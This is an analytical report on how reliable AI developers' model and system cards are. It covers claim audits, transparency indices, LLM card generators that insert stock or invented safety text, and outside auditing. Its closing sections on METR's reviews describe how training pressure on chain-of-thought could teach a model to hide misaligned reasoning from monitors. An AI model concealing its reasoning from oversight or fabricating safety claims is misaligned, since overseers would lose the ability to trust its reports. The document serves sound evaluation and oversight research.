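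The claims Mahule examined come from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that tests other organisations' models. The percentages therefore don't describe large developers' system cards, and the overall figure mixes first-party and third-party claims. If the HELM reports are better documented than the cards, as one would expect from a project devoted to testing, the share of well-supported claims in the cards alone is below 38.1 percent.

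Mahule gives a range of 33.5 to 42.8 percent for the overall share, which is almost exactly the range that results from treating the 412 claims as independent. Claims from the same card probably share strengths and weaknesses, so the real uncertainty is likely to be greater. The range also does not account for disagreement about what counts as "well supported". Another person applying the same scale might sort the claims differently, and neither Chaudhury's abstract nor Mahule's reports a check by a second coder.

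Auditors also have to decide what counts as a claim. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines 17 claims about models that have been shrunk to cost less to run. Six model cards from one publisher had the same kind of evidence behind them, but the claim appeared as a sentence in three, as two scores side by side in two, and only as a table cell in one. An audit that counts sentences would miss the last three. A developer could improve its record in such an audit by printing only the numbers and leaving readers to draw the conclusion. This study also had no second coder, but its archived sources and the script for retrieving them were released, so anyone can check the classification.

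Claims that fail these audits may still be true. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was 52 percent overall, but only 17 percent for protecting model weights from theft, where 11 companies scored zero. Model weights are these companies' most valuable files, so some of the 11 probably do protect them but prefer not to describe their defences to potential thieves. The paper still concludes that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

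Developers' scores mostly held up when outsiders reran them. This is some evidence of honesty, but it doesn't earn their other claims the same trust, because a developer is much less likely to be caught misreporting a private test of deception than a public science quiz. Careless mistakes are also more likely to go unnoticed when nobody else can repeat the test. OpenAI corrected its misconfigured HealthBench runs within three weeks, but a similar mistake in a private test might never be found.

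### What developers leave out, and why

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel and colleagues examined what developers omit as well as what they claim. They scored 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. They looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, privacy, environmental costs, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content.

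The scale runs from 0 to 3. A report scored 0 on a topic if it contained no evaluation of that topic, 1 if it had only a vague statement such as "We check for X", 2 if it gave a concrete result but little about the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail to understand and interpret the result. The sentence about refusals would score 1, or 2 if the developer added the two percentages and the name of the test.

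Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' reports 2.64. Developers' release reports alone did worse, averaging 0.56 when the study's quarterly averages are weighted by the number of models. The 0.77 therefore presumably includes reports that developers published later.

Part of the gap comes from how Reuel and colleagues collected the sources. They searched for outside studies topic by topic, but scored every release report on all seven topics and gave it a 0 for each one it omitted. An outside paper that dealt only with bias would average at most 0.43 if scored the same way, so the outsiders' 2.64 must leave out the topics they did not cover. The comparison shows that outsiders who study a topic usually describe their work in detail, while developers often don't report on the topic at all, but this doesn't mean that outsiders describe the same tests three times as well.

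Reuel and colleagues also found that developers had become less forthcoming. Meta reported in detail on bias for its early models, OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Google and Anthropic followed a similar pattern. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.5 a year later, and to 0.18 by the third quarter of 2025.

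The trend for bias is less clear. The average score fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third, the last in the study. Those quarters cover only 22 and 11 models respectively, from a changing mix of developers, so a few detailed reports can move the average a lot. The study also ends before any of the 2026 cards were published.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025 to find out why developers omit information. An interviewee at a for-profit company called the environment a touchy subject because "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said their company downplayed bias in the current political climate. The same person said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

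Other reasons were more innocent. Interviewees said that good tests for many of the topics do not exist and take a long time to design, and that some organisations lack the staff to run them. Developers also cannot always get the information they need. For example, a model's environmental impact depends on where the data centre gets its electricity, and some computing companies will not disclose where their data centres are.

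A missing result is weak evidence of bad news if the developer left it out because it looked bad, but it means very little if no good test exists. Reuel and colleagues think that environmental reporting fell because developers stopped prioritising it, since they had done it before. They attribute the gaps on privacy and working conditions mainly to a lack of reliable methods. Ten interviews are too few to show how common each reason is, and the researchers acknowledge that smaller organisations and most of the world outside Europe and North America are poorly represented.

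These findings are only partly about model behaviour. Four of the seven topics concern costs, labour or privacy, and the study left out joint evaluations with organisations such as METR and Apollo Research because they covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. Anthropic, whose system cards run to hundreds of pages, averaged 0.51 overall. It averaged 1.33 for sensitive content but scored zero on environmental costs and on working conditions.

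The scores also measure only whether an evaluation was reported and in how much detail. Reuel and colleagues did not check whether the evaluations were any good or the reports correct. A detailed claim can be wrong, as Anthropic's first description of its ARC-AGI-1 training data was, and a vague sentence about refusals could be true. But detail makes errors easier to find. The researchers were careful in their scoring, with two people independently rating 390 of the items and a lead author settling disagreements.

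### Late and missing documents

Some developers publish a model card weeks after releasing the model, so people use the model before they can read, let alone check, the developer's account of its safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card in April. xAI launched Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes other safety reports that came out months after a launch or not at all, and adds that xAI missed its deadline for a promised safety document. It also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI employees felt they had too little time to finish their tests. OpenAI responded to the criticism with a web page of safety results, which it promised to update periodically. The page covers harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's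 safety training), factual errors and how models handle conflicting instructions.

Leading developers now normally publish model cards. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns these documents into trading cards, covers 28 documents from nine developers, dated from April 2025 to September 2026. OpenAI published nine of these and Anthropic seven. Others cover xAI's Grok 4.6 and models from two Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek.

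The collection does not show whether these cards came out on time. It dates DeepSeek V4 Pro to August 2026, but CAISI had evaluated a model of that name in April. The card may have been late, or the date may refer to a newer version. A published card may also lack information that readers need.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic record of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. A company gets one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators on which it discloses enough information. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored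 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36.

Part of the drop since 2024 comes from changes to the Index. Stanford CRFM's researchers replaced some indicators and made others stricter, according to the project's website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They also scored four companies for the first time, including the two that came last.

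The share of companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices when approached also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. The researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher. But Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14 even though both submitted reports in both years, and Wan and colleagues found cases of companies no longer disclosing information they had disclosed before.

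The findings on evaluations match those of the two claim audits. Wan and colleagues conclude that companies test their main models extensively, but often explain too little about their methods for outsiders to reproduce the results. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their models' risks or their efforts to reduce those risks. The Index came out in December 2025, before xAI's card for Grok 4.6.

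IBM's score weakens the argument that trade secrets rule out fuller disclosure, but doesn't refute it. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may demand documentation before they buy, and it is not competing to build the most capable model. The Index is also a rough measure of how well developers report on their models' behaviour. About a third of its indicators concern data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, so a company could score badly and still document its safety tests well.

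If a safety test was in a model's training data, the model's score may show only that it has learned the expected answers. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

Legal requirements have not yet closed this gap. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so. It reviewed five summaries from other developers and gave four a passing grade. Some came from small teams, which makes it hard to argue that the task is too burdensome for the largest companies.

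Someone would still have to verify the summaries once they were published. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that existing privacy and consumer-protection agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate a misleading disclosure about training data, and that there are not yet reliable technical methods for checking such a disclosure by examining the model itself. It recommends that governments build the means of verification before requiring disclosures.

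## The case for letting software write the documentation

Some of the gaps in developers' documents exist because writing documentation is slow and a small team may have nobody to spare for it. Card generators are programs that use language models to draft a model card from a model's papers, code and repository files. Proponents argue that these programs can do the job in minutes, using the same format for every model and giving a source beside each statement.

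### Blank, uneven and outdated cards

Much of the evidence that people neglect model cards comes from Hugging Face. *What's documented in AI?* counted 74,970 model repositories there on October 1, 2022, and found cards in 32,111 of them (42.8 percent). The models with cards accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads, so few people used most of the undocumented ones. But many sections of the existing cards were empty. The number of repositories was also doubling every 22 weeks, so anyone trying to improve the cards by hand had little chance of keeping up.

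By 2025 Hugging Face hosted about 2 million models, and 67 percent had a model card, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). The median card was 238 words long. A card of that length would have about 26 words for each of the nine headings that Mitchell and colleagues proposed.

The cards also often omit the subjects that matter most for judging a model's behaviour. In *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) found that only 30.5 percent of 2,495 human-written cards mentioned a weakness or limitation, and 15.2 percent mentioned bias. They attribute this partly to Hugging Face letting developers decide what to report. In *AdaQE-CG*, Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026) scored 123,013 model cards for completeness and found that those for text-generation models, by far the largest group, tended to be slightly less complete than the rest.

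Cards also go out of date. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which offers a card generator called the MCG Toolkit, says that documentation lags behind development and is often outdated by the time a model ships. A program that redrafts a card whenever the files change would help. It might also have shortened the wait for documents such as Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only if the delay came from writing rather than testing or approval.

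The drafting itself costs little. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten language models at writing cards, and the one that scored highest for quality cost less than a quarter as much to run as GPT-5-Mini, which came second.

### How a card generator works

To fill in the "limitations" field for a new speech-recognition model, a generator first gathers documents about the model. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues collected an academic paper, the introductory file from the GitHub repository, and the Hugging Face page for each model. They did the same for datasets, which have their own cards. A language model then checked that all three documents described the same model or dataset, which cut 4,068 candidate sets to 2,541. The generator splits the documents into passages of about 1,024 tokens, which overlap slightly so that it doesn't lose a point that runs across a break.

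Next, the generator looks for passages relevant to the field. Liu and colleagues' system, CardGen, breaks the question about limitations into smaller questions and asks a language model which sections of the paper are likely to answer them. The language model also makes up an answer, such as "the model struggles with strong accents", and CardGen searches those sections for passages that resemble it. CardGen uses the made-up answer only for this search. Searching with it works better than searching with the question, because a real passage about accents looks more like an answer than a question.

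The *MetaGAI* system instead has a language model read every passage and score its relevance to each field from 0 to 4. This step performed poorly when Zhang, Li and colleagues tested five models on 276 matches between passages and fields that two experts had agreed on. The best model's first choice was right 63.5 percent of the time, and its first five choices covered only 46.9 percent of the correct matches. If the model misses the one paragraph on accents, the card will probably omit that limitation.

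The generator then drafts the text. CardGen answers 31 questions one at a time and gives the language model a role for each, such as "practical ethicist" for the question about bias and risks. In the *MetaGAI* system, three small language models each draft every field and must attach a word-for-word quotation from the source and a confidence rating. They must also describe only the model that the paper introduces, because papers compare their model with several others and a careless draft could report another model's limitations.

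CardGen stops after the draft, but the *MetaGAI* system adds an editor, a larger language model that checks the three drafts against the sources. The editor removes claims the sources don't support, then picks the best draft or merges what is left into one to three sentences. Two doctoral students rated 100 of the results, half of them for datasets, without knowing which system had produced them. The edited cards averaged about 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for unedited drafts.

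The generator never runs the model it describes. It can report that the speech model fails on strong accents only if somebody tested accents and wrote the result down. If the developer overstates in its paper how well the model works, the card may repeat the overstatement, as Liu and colleagues warn. Generating the card automatically doesn't make it a third-party assessment, because the developer still chooses which tests to run and which files to feed in. With NVIDIA's tool, the developer can also rewrite the guidance on how to phrase each field and edit the text before publishing.

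### How accurate the generated cards are

Liu and colleagues had people rate 50 cards written by humans and by several language models of the time. Higher scores are better:

| Writer | Completeness | Accuracy | Quality of references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.92 | 6.66 | 6.13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.28 | 6.56 | 6.75 |
| GPT-4 | 5.99 | 6.04 | 5.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.24 | 4.51 | 4.28 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.50 | 1.84 | 1.63 |

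Claude 3 Opus wrote far more complete cards than the humans did and was about as accurate. Its cards were more complete partly because they were longer, typically more than 4,000 words. The human cards were rewrites by Hugging Face's staff and were shorter than most developers' own. The table also shows how much accuracy depends on which language model generates the cards.

Accuracy also varied by subject. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade what share of the statements in each answer the retrieved passages supported. For GPT-4's own answers, the share was 86 percent in the summaries of test results but 64 percent in the answers about bias, risks and limitations.

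NVIDIA's tool follows a similar sequence and checks each answer before accepting it. It produces an overview and four "subcards", on bias, explainability, privacy, and safety and security. NVIDIA reports that in its own tests the tool filled in 91 percent of fields and that 76 percent of the filled fields were correct. On those figures, a card with 100 fields would have about 69 correct entries, 22 wrong ones and 9 blanks.

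These numbers don't quite fit the rest of NVIDIA's account. Its table of results gives accuracies of about 80 to 92 percent, all higher than the supposed overall figure of 76 percent. NVIDIA also says the tool takes less than a minute for most repositories, but only two of the table's five rows are under 60 seconds. More importantly, the table covers only the overview, and NVIDIA gives no separate accuracy figures for the subcards, where a reader would look for safety information.

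NVIDIA also tested the tool on code with all the documentation removed. The tool filled in 61 percent of fields, and its accuracy fell to 28 percent on a stricter measure that covers only fields whose content can be verified. NVIDIA says that the tool writes "not found" rather than guessing when its confidence is low. That is hard to reconcile with the results, because if all 100 fields on a card could be verified, at most 28 would be right, so at least 33 of the 61 filled fields would be wrong.

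### MCTidy and MCGenie

The most detailed measurements come from *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, by Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026). They built MCTidy, which rearranges an existing card to fit a standard template, and MCGenie, which writes a new card from a model's files.

Toma and colleagues tested both tools on the same 48 models, which are far from typical. From 944,178 models on Hugging Face, they took the 1,000 most popular and kept only those with an English card of at least 1,000 words, not counting code. They then dropped models derived from other models, kept one card per organisation, and removed unsuitable cases by hand. Long cards made sense for testing whether MCTidy loses information, but a 1,000-word card is more than four times as long as the median card on Hugging Face. Popular models are also likely to have better papers and tidier files than most. Toma and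 colleagues accept that the tools may do worse on ordinary models, which are most in need of documentation.

To test MCTidy, the researchers broke each original card into a checklist of single facts, with a median of 69 per card, and one of them looked for each fact in the rearranged version. They report that a median of 93.8 percent of the facts were kept, 1.6 percent were partly missing and 4.5 percent were missing entirely. On a card with 69 facts, MCTidy would keep about 65, lose part of one and drop three.

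One card did much worse than the median, keeping only 47.9 percent of its items. Not all the omissions were trivial. MCTidy often dropped advice on how to use the model and developers' reasons for what they had done, including one developer's statement of what an evaluation was meant to find out.

It also put invented or misread content into 147 of 1,440 subsections, or about three per card. Its instructions were to move existing text without adding any, and to write "Not available" where the card had no relevant text. Toma and colleagues give the share as 10.1 percent in some places and 10.2 in others; the correctly rounded figure is 10.2.

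MCGenie's task was harder because it had to write each card without seeing the original. It gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each model's files and any associated paper, and told it to cite a source for every piece of information and to write "Insufficient information" where the files had no answer. A jury of language models then compared each subsection with the files. Toma and colleagues report that the jury found no errors in 54.17 percent of the 48 cards, or 26 cards. With so few cards, the true rate for similar models could be from about 40 to 68 percent.

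The other 22 cards had between one and three faulty subsections each, about 31 in total. The result sounds worse when counted by card, because nearly half the cards contained an error but only about 2 percent of the subsections did.

Neither figure is certain, because nobody checked the jury's verdicts by hand and one of the jurors was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written the cards. The jury also counted only errors in what MCGenie wrote, so blank fields did not count as errors. MCGenie left the training datasets field empty in 17 cards and the caveats field empty in 12, while each field was empty in 3 of the human-written cards.

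About 60 percent of the errors that the jury found were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. Another 23 percent were guesses, including a claim about a model's language abilities that MCGenie seems to have based on the model's name. Some mistakes came from accurately copying a source that didn't match the model people download. For example, MCGenie wrote that OpenAI's speech model Whisper large-v3 splits sound into 80 frequency channels, a figure it copied from the paper, but that version's configuration file gives 128.

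Papers were the most useful input. When Toma and colleagues withheld them for the 26 models that had one, MCGenie left the section on ethical considerations blank for 18. With all the files available, it had left the section blank for 15 of the full 48. The tool probably depended on papers because developers explain their choices and report their tests there, while configuration files contain only technical settings. The result also counts in MCGenie's favour, because it usually left the section empty when it lacked its main source.

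### Why likeness to a human card does not show truth

Toma and colleagues also compared each MCGenie card with the human-written card for the same model and found an average similarity of 0.9, where 1 would mean the same content. To measure similarity, they used a program to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how closely the two lists, treated as vectors, pointed in the same direction.

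This measure mostly reflects a text's topic. "The model refuses 92 percent of harmful requests" and "The model refuses 29 percent of harmful requests" differ by one number and would probably score as very similar, though the second describes a much more dangerous model. The human-written card may also be wrong, in which case a generated card that resembles it is wrong too.

Two of the study's results show that a similarity score of about 0.9 guarantees little. The fields with the highest similarity, at 0.88 to 0.91, included several, such as decision thresholds, that matched because they were mostly empty in both cards. And when the researchers withheld the papers, MCGenie could no longer fill in the citation for any of the 26 models or explain why the developer had chosen its training data, yet the typical card was still 0.91 similar to the version written with the paper.

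### Stock text in place of evidence

The most serious weakness of card generators is templated text, which fills a required field but would read the same for another model. A reader can catch a wrong dataset size by looking it up, but a statement that the developer considered ethical risks and encourages responsible use contains nothing to check, and it makes an untested model look as if someone had assessed it.

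MCTidy's mistakes follow this pattern. It invented content most often in two fields, ethical considerations and primary intended users, each of which had problems in 15 of the 48 cards. In ten cards, it filled the ethics section with the template's instructions to the writer. It also often listed the template's example users, "researchers, developers, businesses, or educators", as a model's intended users when the original card had named only a few of them or none. For DeepSeek-V2-Chat, it added broad claims about safety practices that were not in the original card.

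Toma and colleagues consider these additions low-risk because they are vague and easy to spot. That is reasonable for someone who can compare the new card with the original, but a reader who sees only the new card cannot tell that DeepSeek did not make those claims.

*MetaGAI* may show the same thing on a larger scale. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured how similar the drafts from their three small language models were, field by field, across all 2,541 entries. The drafts for "Ethical Considerations" had an average similarity of 0.848, among the highest of any field. The researchers attribute this mainly to a lack of evidence, arguing that when the sources contain nothing on the subject, the models produce similar "placeholder responses".

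This explanation is plausible, but the appendix they cite for it shows only that fields with less information in the reference cards are harder to generate well, and that the amount of information accounts for 31 percent of the variation between fields. It does not count placeholders. "Placeholder" is also ambiguous. Three models would agree almost perfectly if they all correctly wrote "The paper does not discuss ethics", or if they all wrote the same paragraph about responsible use without any evidence. We can't tell from the figure of 0.848 whether the models left honest blanks or wrote stock text, so MCTidy's output, which people read line by line, is the better evidence of templating.

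### Faithfulness, completeness and a formula that rewards filler

Zhang, Li and colleagues describe a "fundamental" trade-off between faithfulness, meaning that the sources support what a card contains, and completeness. Their results don't show it clearly, although it makes sense that a cautious writer would leave more blanks. Of the ten models they tested, Qwen3-30B had the best scores for both on model cards, with 4.50 out of 5 for faithfulness and 0.786 for completeness. GPT-5-Mini was nearly as faithful, at 4.32, but scored only 0.216 for completeness, while GPT-5-Nano did worst on both. The researchers mainly use "trade-off" to describe the fact that their most faithful model still left out 21 percent of the fields.

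The researchers also gave Qwen3-30B all the sources instead of only the paper. The human raters' scores barely changed, and the researchers concluded that the model was failing to find and combine information it had been given. But the raters scored qualities such as accuracy and usefulness, so their scores don't directly show whether the model filled in more fields.

The formula for completeness has a more basic problem. It takes the fields that the reference card fills in and calculates what share of them the generated card also fills in:

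completeness = (fields filled in both cards) / (fields filled in the reference card)

The formula doesn't account for what the fields contain. Suppose a form has ten required fields and a model's sources have evidence for six. One tool fills in those six and leaves four blank. Another fills in the same six and writes stock text in the other four. If the reference card has all ten fields filled, the first tool scores 0.6 and the second scores 1.0.

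The reference card might instead be honest, with only the six supported fields filled in. Both tools then score 6/6, or 1.0:

| | Reference fills all ten fields | Reference fills only the six with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that leaves four blank | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Tool that adds stock text | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Stock text raises the score in the first case and does not lower it in the second. A developer that chose its card generator by this measure alone would have no reason to prefer the honest tool. The first case could well arise in practice, because language models wrote the reference cards in *MetaGAI* and may have filled some fields with stock text.

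Two scores would solve the problem. The first would be the share of fields with evidence that were filled in, and the second would be the share of filled fields that had evidence. Both tools would get 6/6 on the first. On the second, the tool that filled in only the six fields with evidence would get 6/6, and the tool that filled in ten would get 6/10. Deciding which fields have evidence would take more work than counting blanks, although software may be able to help by checking statements against their sources.

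*MetaGAI* limits the damage by having graders score faithfulness separately. A company that only needs to pass a compliance check may not do the same. NVIDIA promotes its tool partly by saying that missing required fields create "unnecessary audit risk", but if an auditor checks only whether the fields are filled in, stock text removes that risk just as effectively as evidence would.

### Borrowing from similar models

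*AdaQE-CG*, by Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, describes a system that fills in model cards. It first searches the model's paper for each answer, rewording its query up to ten times. If a field is still empty, it writes the entry using popular and unusually complete cards from up to ten similar models. It can borrow intended uses, limitations and ethical considerations from those cards, but not details specific to one model, such as the developer's name.

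This is deliberate templating. A model's behaviour depends heavily on its training and safeguards, which architecture doesn't reveal. Even Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share their weights, have different safeguards. Models with the same architecture may well share some limitations, and a warning borrowed from a similar model could be useful if the card labelled it as borrowed. Without that label, the card would present findings about one model as findings about another, even if nobody had tested the second.

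People rated the AdaQE-CG cards less favourably than language models did. Two groups of master's students rated cards for 50 models on a five-point scale. They gave the human-annotated cards averages of 3.98 and 3.50, and the AdaQE-CG cards 3.74 and 3.32. In a separate test, two language models scored the AdaQE-CG cards slightly higher than the human ones, by 4.33 to 4.29 and by 4.46 to 4.33. The students may have noticed generic text that the language models did not penalise, though the scores can't show this. The students' overall ratings did place the system above two simpler generators, so it is an improvement on earlier software.

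### Templating by people

People were copying text into model cards before card generators existed. Liu and colleagues found that developers often start from somebody else's card instead of the standard template, and that some cards on Hugging Face are copies of others with minimal changes.

Copying is particularly common for derived models, which are made by further training or compressing an existing model. Their cards often repeat the base model's card with small additions, so Toma and colleagues excluded them. They also found that cards from the same organisation tend to share a structure and style even when the models differ, so they kept only one card per organisation, which removed 115 of the remaining 176.

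Much of this copying is harmless. If the licence hasn't changed, the sentence about it shouldn't change either, and describing a test in the same words from one release to the next makes the results easier to compare. Copying causes trouble when it carries over a claim about behaviour. Suppose a developer correctly writes in a base model's card that the model refuses to help write malicious software. Someone then trains the model further on programming tasks, which may weaken its refusals, and copies the card. The claim may now be false, but readers can't tell that from the wording, which hasn't changed.

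The same can happen between two releases from one developer. A statement that the model "rarely misreports its own actions" needs new evidence for each new model. If the developer copies it from the previous card without repeating the test, readers will mistake an old result for a new one.

Software could make this kind of copying more common. According to Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, an analysis of 2 million Hugging Face models found that documentation was getting worse as cards became templated and automatically generated. Liu and colleagues also worry that relying on templates will discourage developers from raising problems the template doesn't cover. But a generator that leaves a field blank when it finds no evidence would be better than a person who pastes in a paragraph, and MCGenie often left such fields blank.

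### A test for templated text

A reader can often detect templated text, whether a person or software wrote it, by replacing the model's name with another model's. If the sentence reads just as well, it gives little information about either model.

The warning that a model "may produce inaccurate or biased output" could describe any language model. So could OpenAI's remark that "Astra still sometimes overreaches", although OpenAI supports it with counts and examples elsewhere in Astra's card. The statement that a monitor flagged Astra 34 times in 54,218 simulated tasks applies only to Astra.

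The test relies on the same reasoning as the earlier example of a developer that calls its new model safer. If a developer puts the same sentence on every card, whether or not it is true, a reader who was 50 percent confident that it was true should still be 50 percent confident after reading it.

Some sentences belong on a model card even though they could apply to hundreds of models. Someone about to rely on a model for medical diagnosis needs to read a warning against it, but the warning isn't evidence that anybody tested the model on medical questions.

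A sentence can also pass the test and be wrong. MCGenie's card for Whisper large-v3 incorrectly lists 80 frequency channels. The figure is specific, the citation is real, and nothing in the wording would make a reader suspicious, so the reader would have to open the configuration file to find the mistake.

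## The case that only outside assessors can make the assessments dependable

A card generator can work only from what the developer gives it, and the developer earns nothing from a model it holds back. Advocates of outside assessment argue that better writing cannot remove this conflict of interest. In their view, readers can depend on a claim about a model's behaviour only if someone with no stake in the model's release has examined the evidence, including any that the developer keeps confidential.

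*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument most fully. It argues that self-assessment falls short for two reasons. People who work closely together tend to keep their doubts to themselves and dismiss warnings. Safety staff may also be pressured to narrow a test or approve a model early so that a launch can go ahead. An outside auditor has no launch date to meet and may have expertise that the developer lacks.

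Brundage and colleagues also argue that a trusted audit would let a careful developer prove that its claims are better founded than a competitor's. Careful testing costs money, but a developer that skips it can still describe its model as safe. If customers can't tell the difference, the careful developer spends more for no commercial benefit.

Some of the paper's authors would benefit from more auditing. Several work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which assess AI models, and the lead author works for AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Their point about incentives applies to them too, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

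### The analogy with financial audit

Investors rely on auditors to examine a company's confidential records and publish an opinion on whether its accounts are sound. Brundage and colleagues compare a system card to a financial statement, and a developer's safety and security measures to the internal controls that an auditor checks. Companies already show their secrets to auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict contracts, which helps to answer the objection that evidence about AI models is too sensitive to share.

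Financial auditing has also failed badly at times. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm was auditing work it had helped to design. After Enron collapsed, the United States created a board to inspect auditors, and its inspectors have repeatedly criticised them for carelessness and box-ticking. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, although much of the public believes that audits guarantee its detection.

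A financial auditor can also rely on detailed accounting rules, but an AI auditor has no equivalent rules for how much evidence a developer needs before it can call a risk "very low". Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no criteria are yet both detailed enough and widely accepted, so two competent auditors could reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

### What auditors would examine

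Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the rest of the company. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot has good safeguards but never see a research version that staff use with more permissions and fewer restrictions. The finding could also go out of date if the developer gave the chatbot a new tool a week later.

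The auditors would therefore examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Hardware records could reveal a training run the company had not disclosed. Interviews could show whether staff follow the written release policy and what pressures they were under when they wrote the system card.

How much an auditor can conclude depends on time and access, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

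| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can use | What the auditor may still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning and some internal documents | Deliberate concealment, undisclosed models, and practices that differ from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of test logs, incident records and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
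| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and to the company's safety decisions | Deception that defeats the monitoring tools or involves several organisations | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates, and the two highest levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for companies at or near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At AAL-1, however, auditors accept most of what the company tells them, so an audit can find mistakes and weak arguments but still depends on the company's honesty.

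Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often mention third-party evaluators only in general terms, with few details of what they did. Google DeepMind, for example, frequently refers to outside assessments without naming the assessors. A reader then can't look up the assessor's own account or find out how much time the assessor had. This finding describes practice at the end of 2025 and rests partly on the researchers' own experience in the field.

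### Four kinds of outside check

The easiest check is to read the document closely, which anyone can do and which can expose contradictions and missing details. For example, Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 cited a survey in which none of 16 staff believed that the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) compares this with the model's system card, which reports that three of the 16 had first called it likely and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the risk report somewhat overstated the result, and a careful reader could have found the discrepancy in the published documents. But reading them can't show whether Anthropic recorded the 16 answers correctly.

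Outsiders can also rerun the developer's tests or run their own, as Epoch AI and CAISI did. This can catch a wrong score or a set of benchmarks that makes the model look better than it is. But outsiders can test only the models they can use, and if they repeat a badly designed test, they may get the same misleading result.

In a review with confidential evidence, the assessor reads the developer's full argument, including passages withheld from the public, and asks questions about it. The assessor can then judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence and whether the developer has left out something important. But most of the evidence comes from the developer, so if staff give a false answer or don't know about a problem, the assessor may not find out.

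An embedded evaluator works inside the company with continuing access to its models, records and staff. The evaluator could notice that the developer had run a test, disliked the result and left it out of the system card. An outsider given a prepared set of documents would probably miss the omission. The evaluator could also see whether a safeguard was still running months after the developer described it. However, people who share an office with the safety team for a year may start to adopt its assumptions, and financial auditors have rules meant to limit this kind of familiarity.

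### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The best-documented reviews that used confidential evidence concern sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that this risk was very low for Anthropic's deployed models. The report was released with two reviews, one by colleagues at Anthropic and one by METR.

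According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts, its internal review and samples of data from its alignment tests. METR also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not penalised the model in training for writing misaligned reasoning. If it had, the model might have learned to leave such reasoning out of its chain of thought, and monitors that read the chain of thought would be less likely to catch misbehaviour.

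Anthropic first indicated that training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that it may not have been, and revised parts of its report. No outsider could have found this mistake by reading the published text or testing the model. But Anthropic found the evidence itself, and METR might never have learned of it if the company had repeated its first answer.

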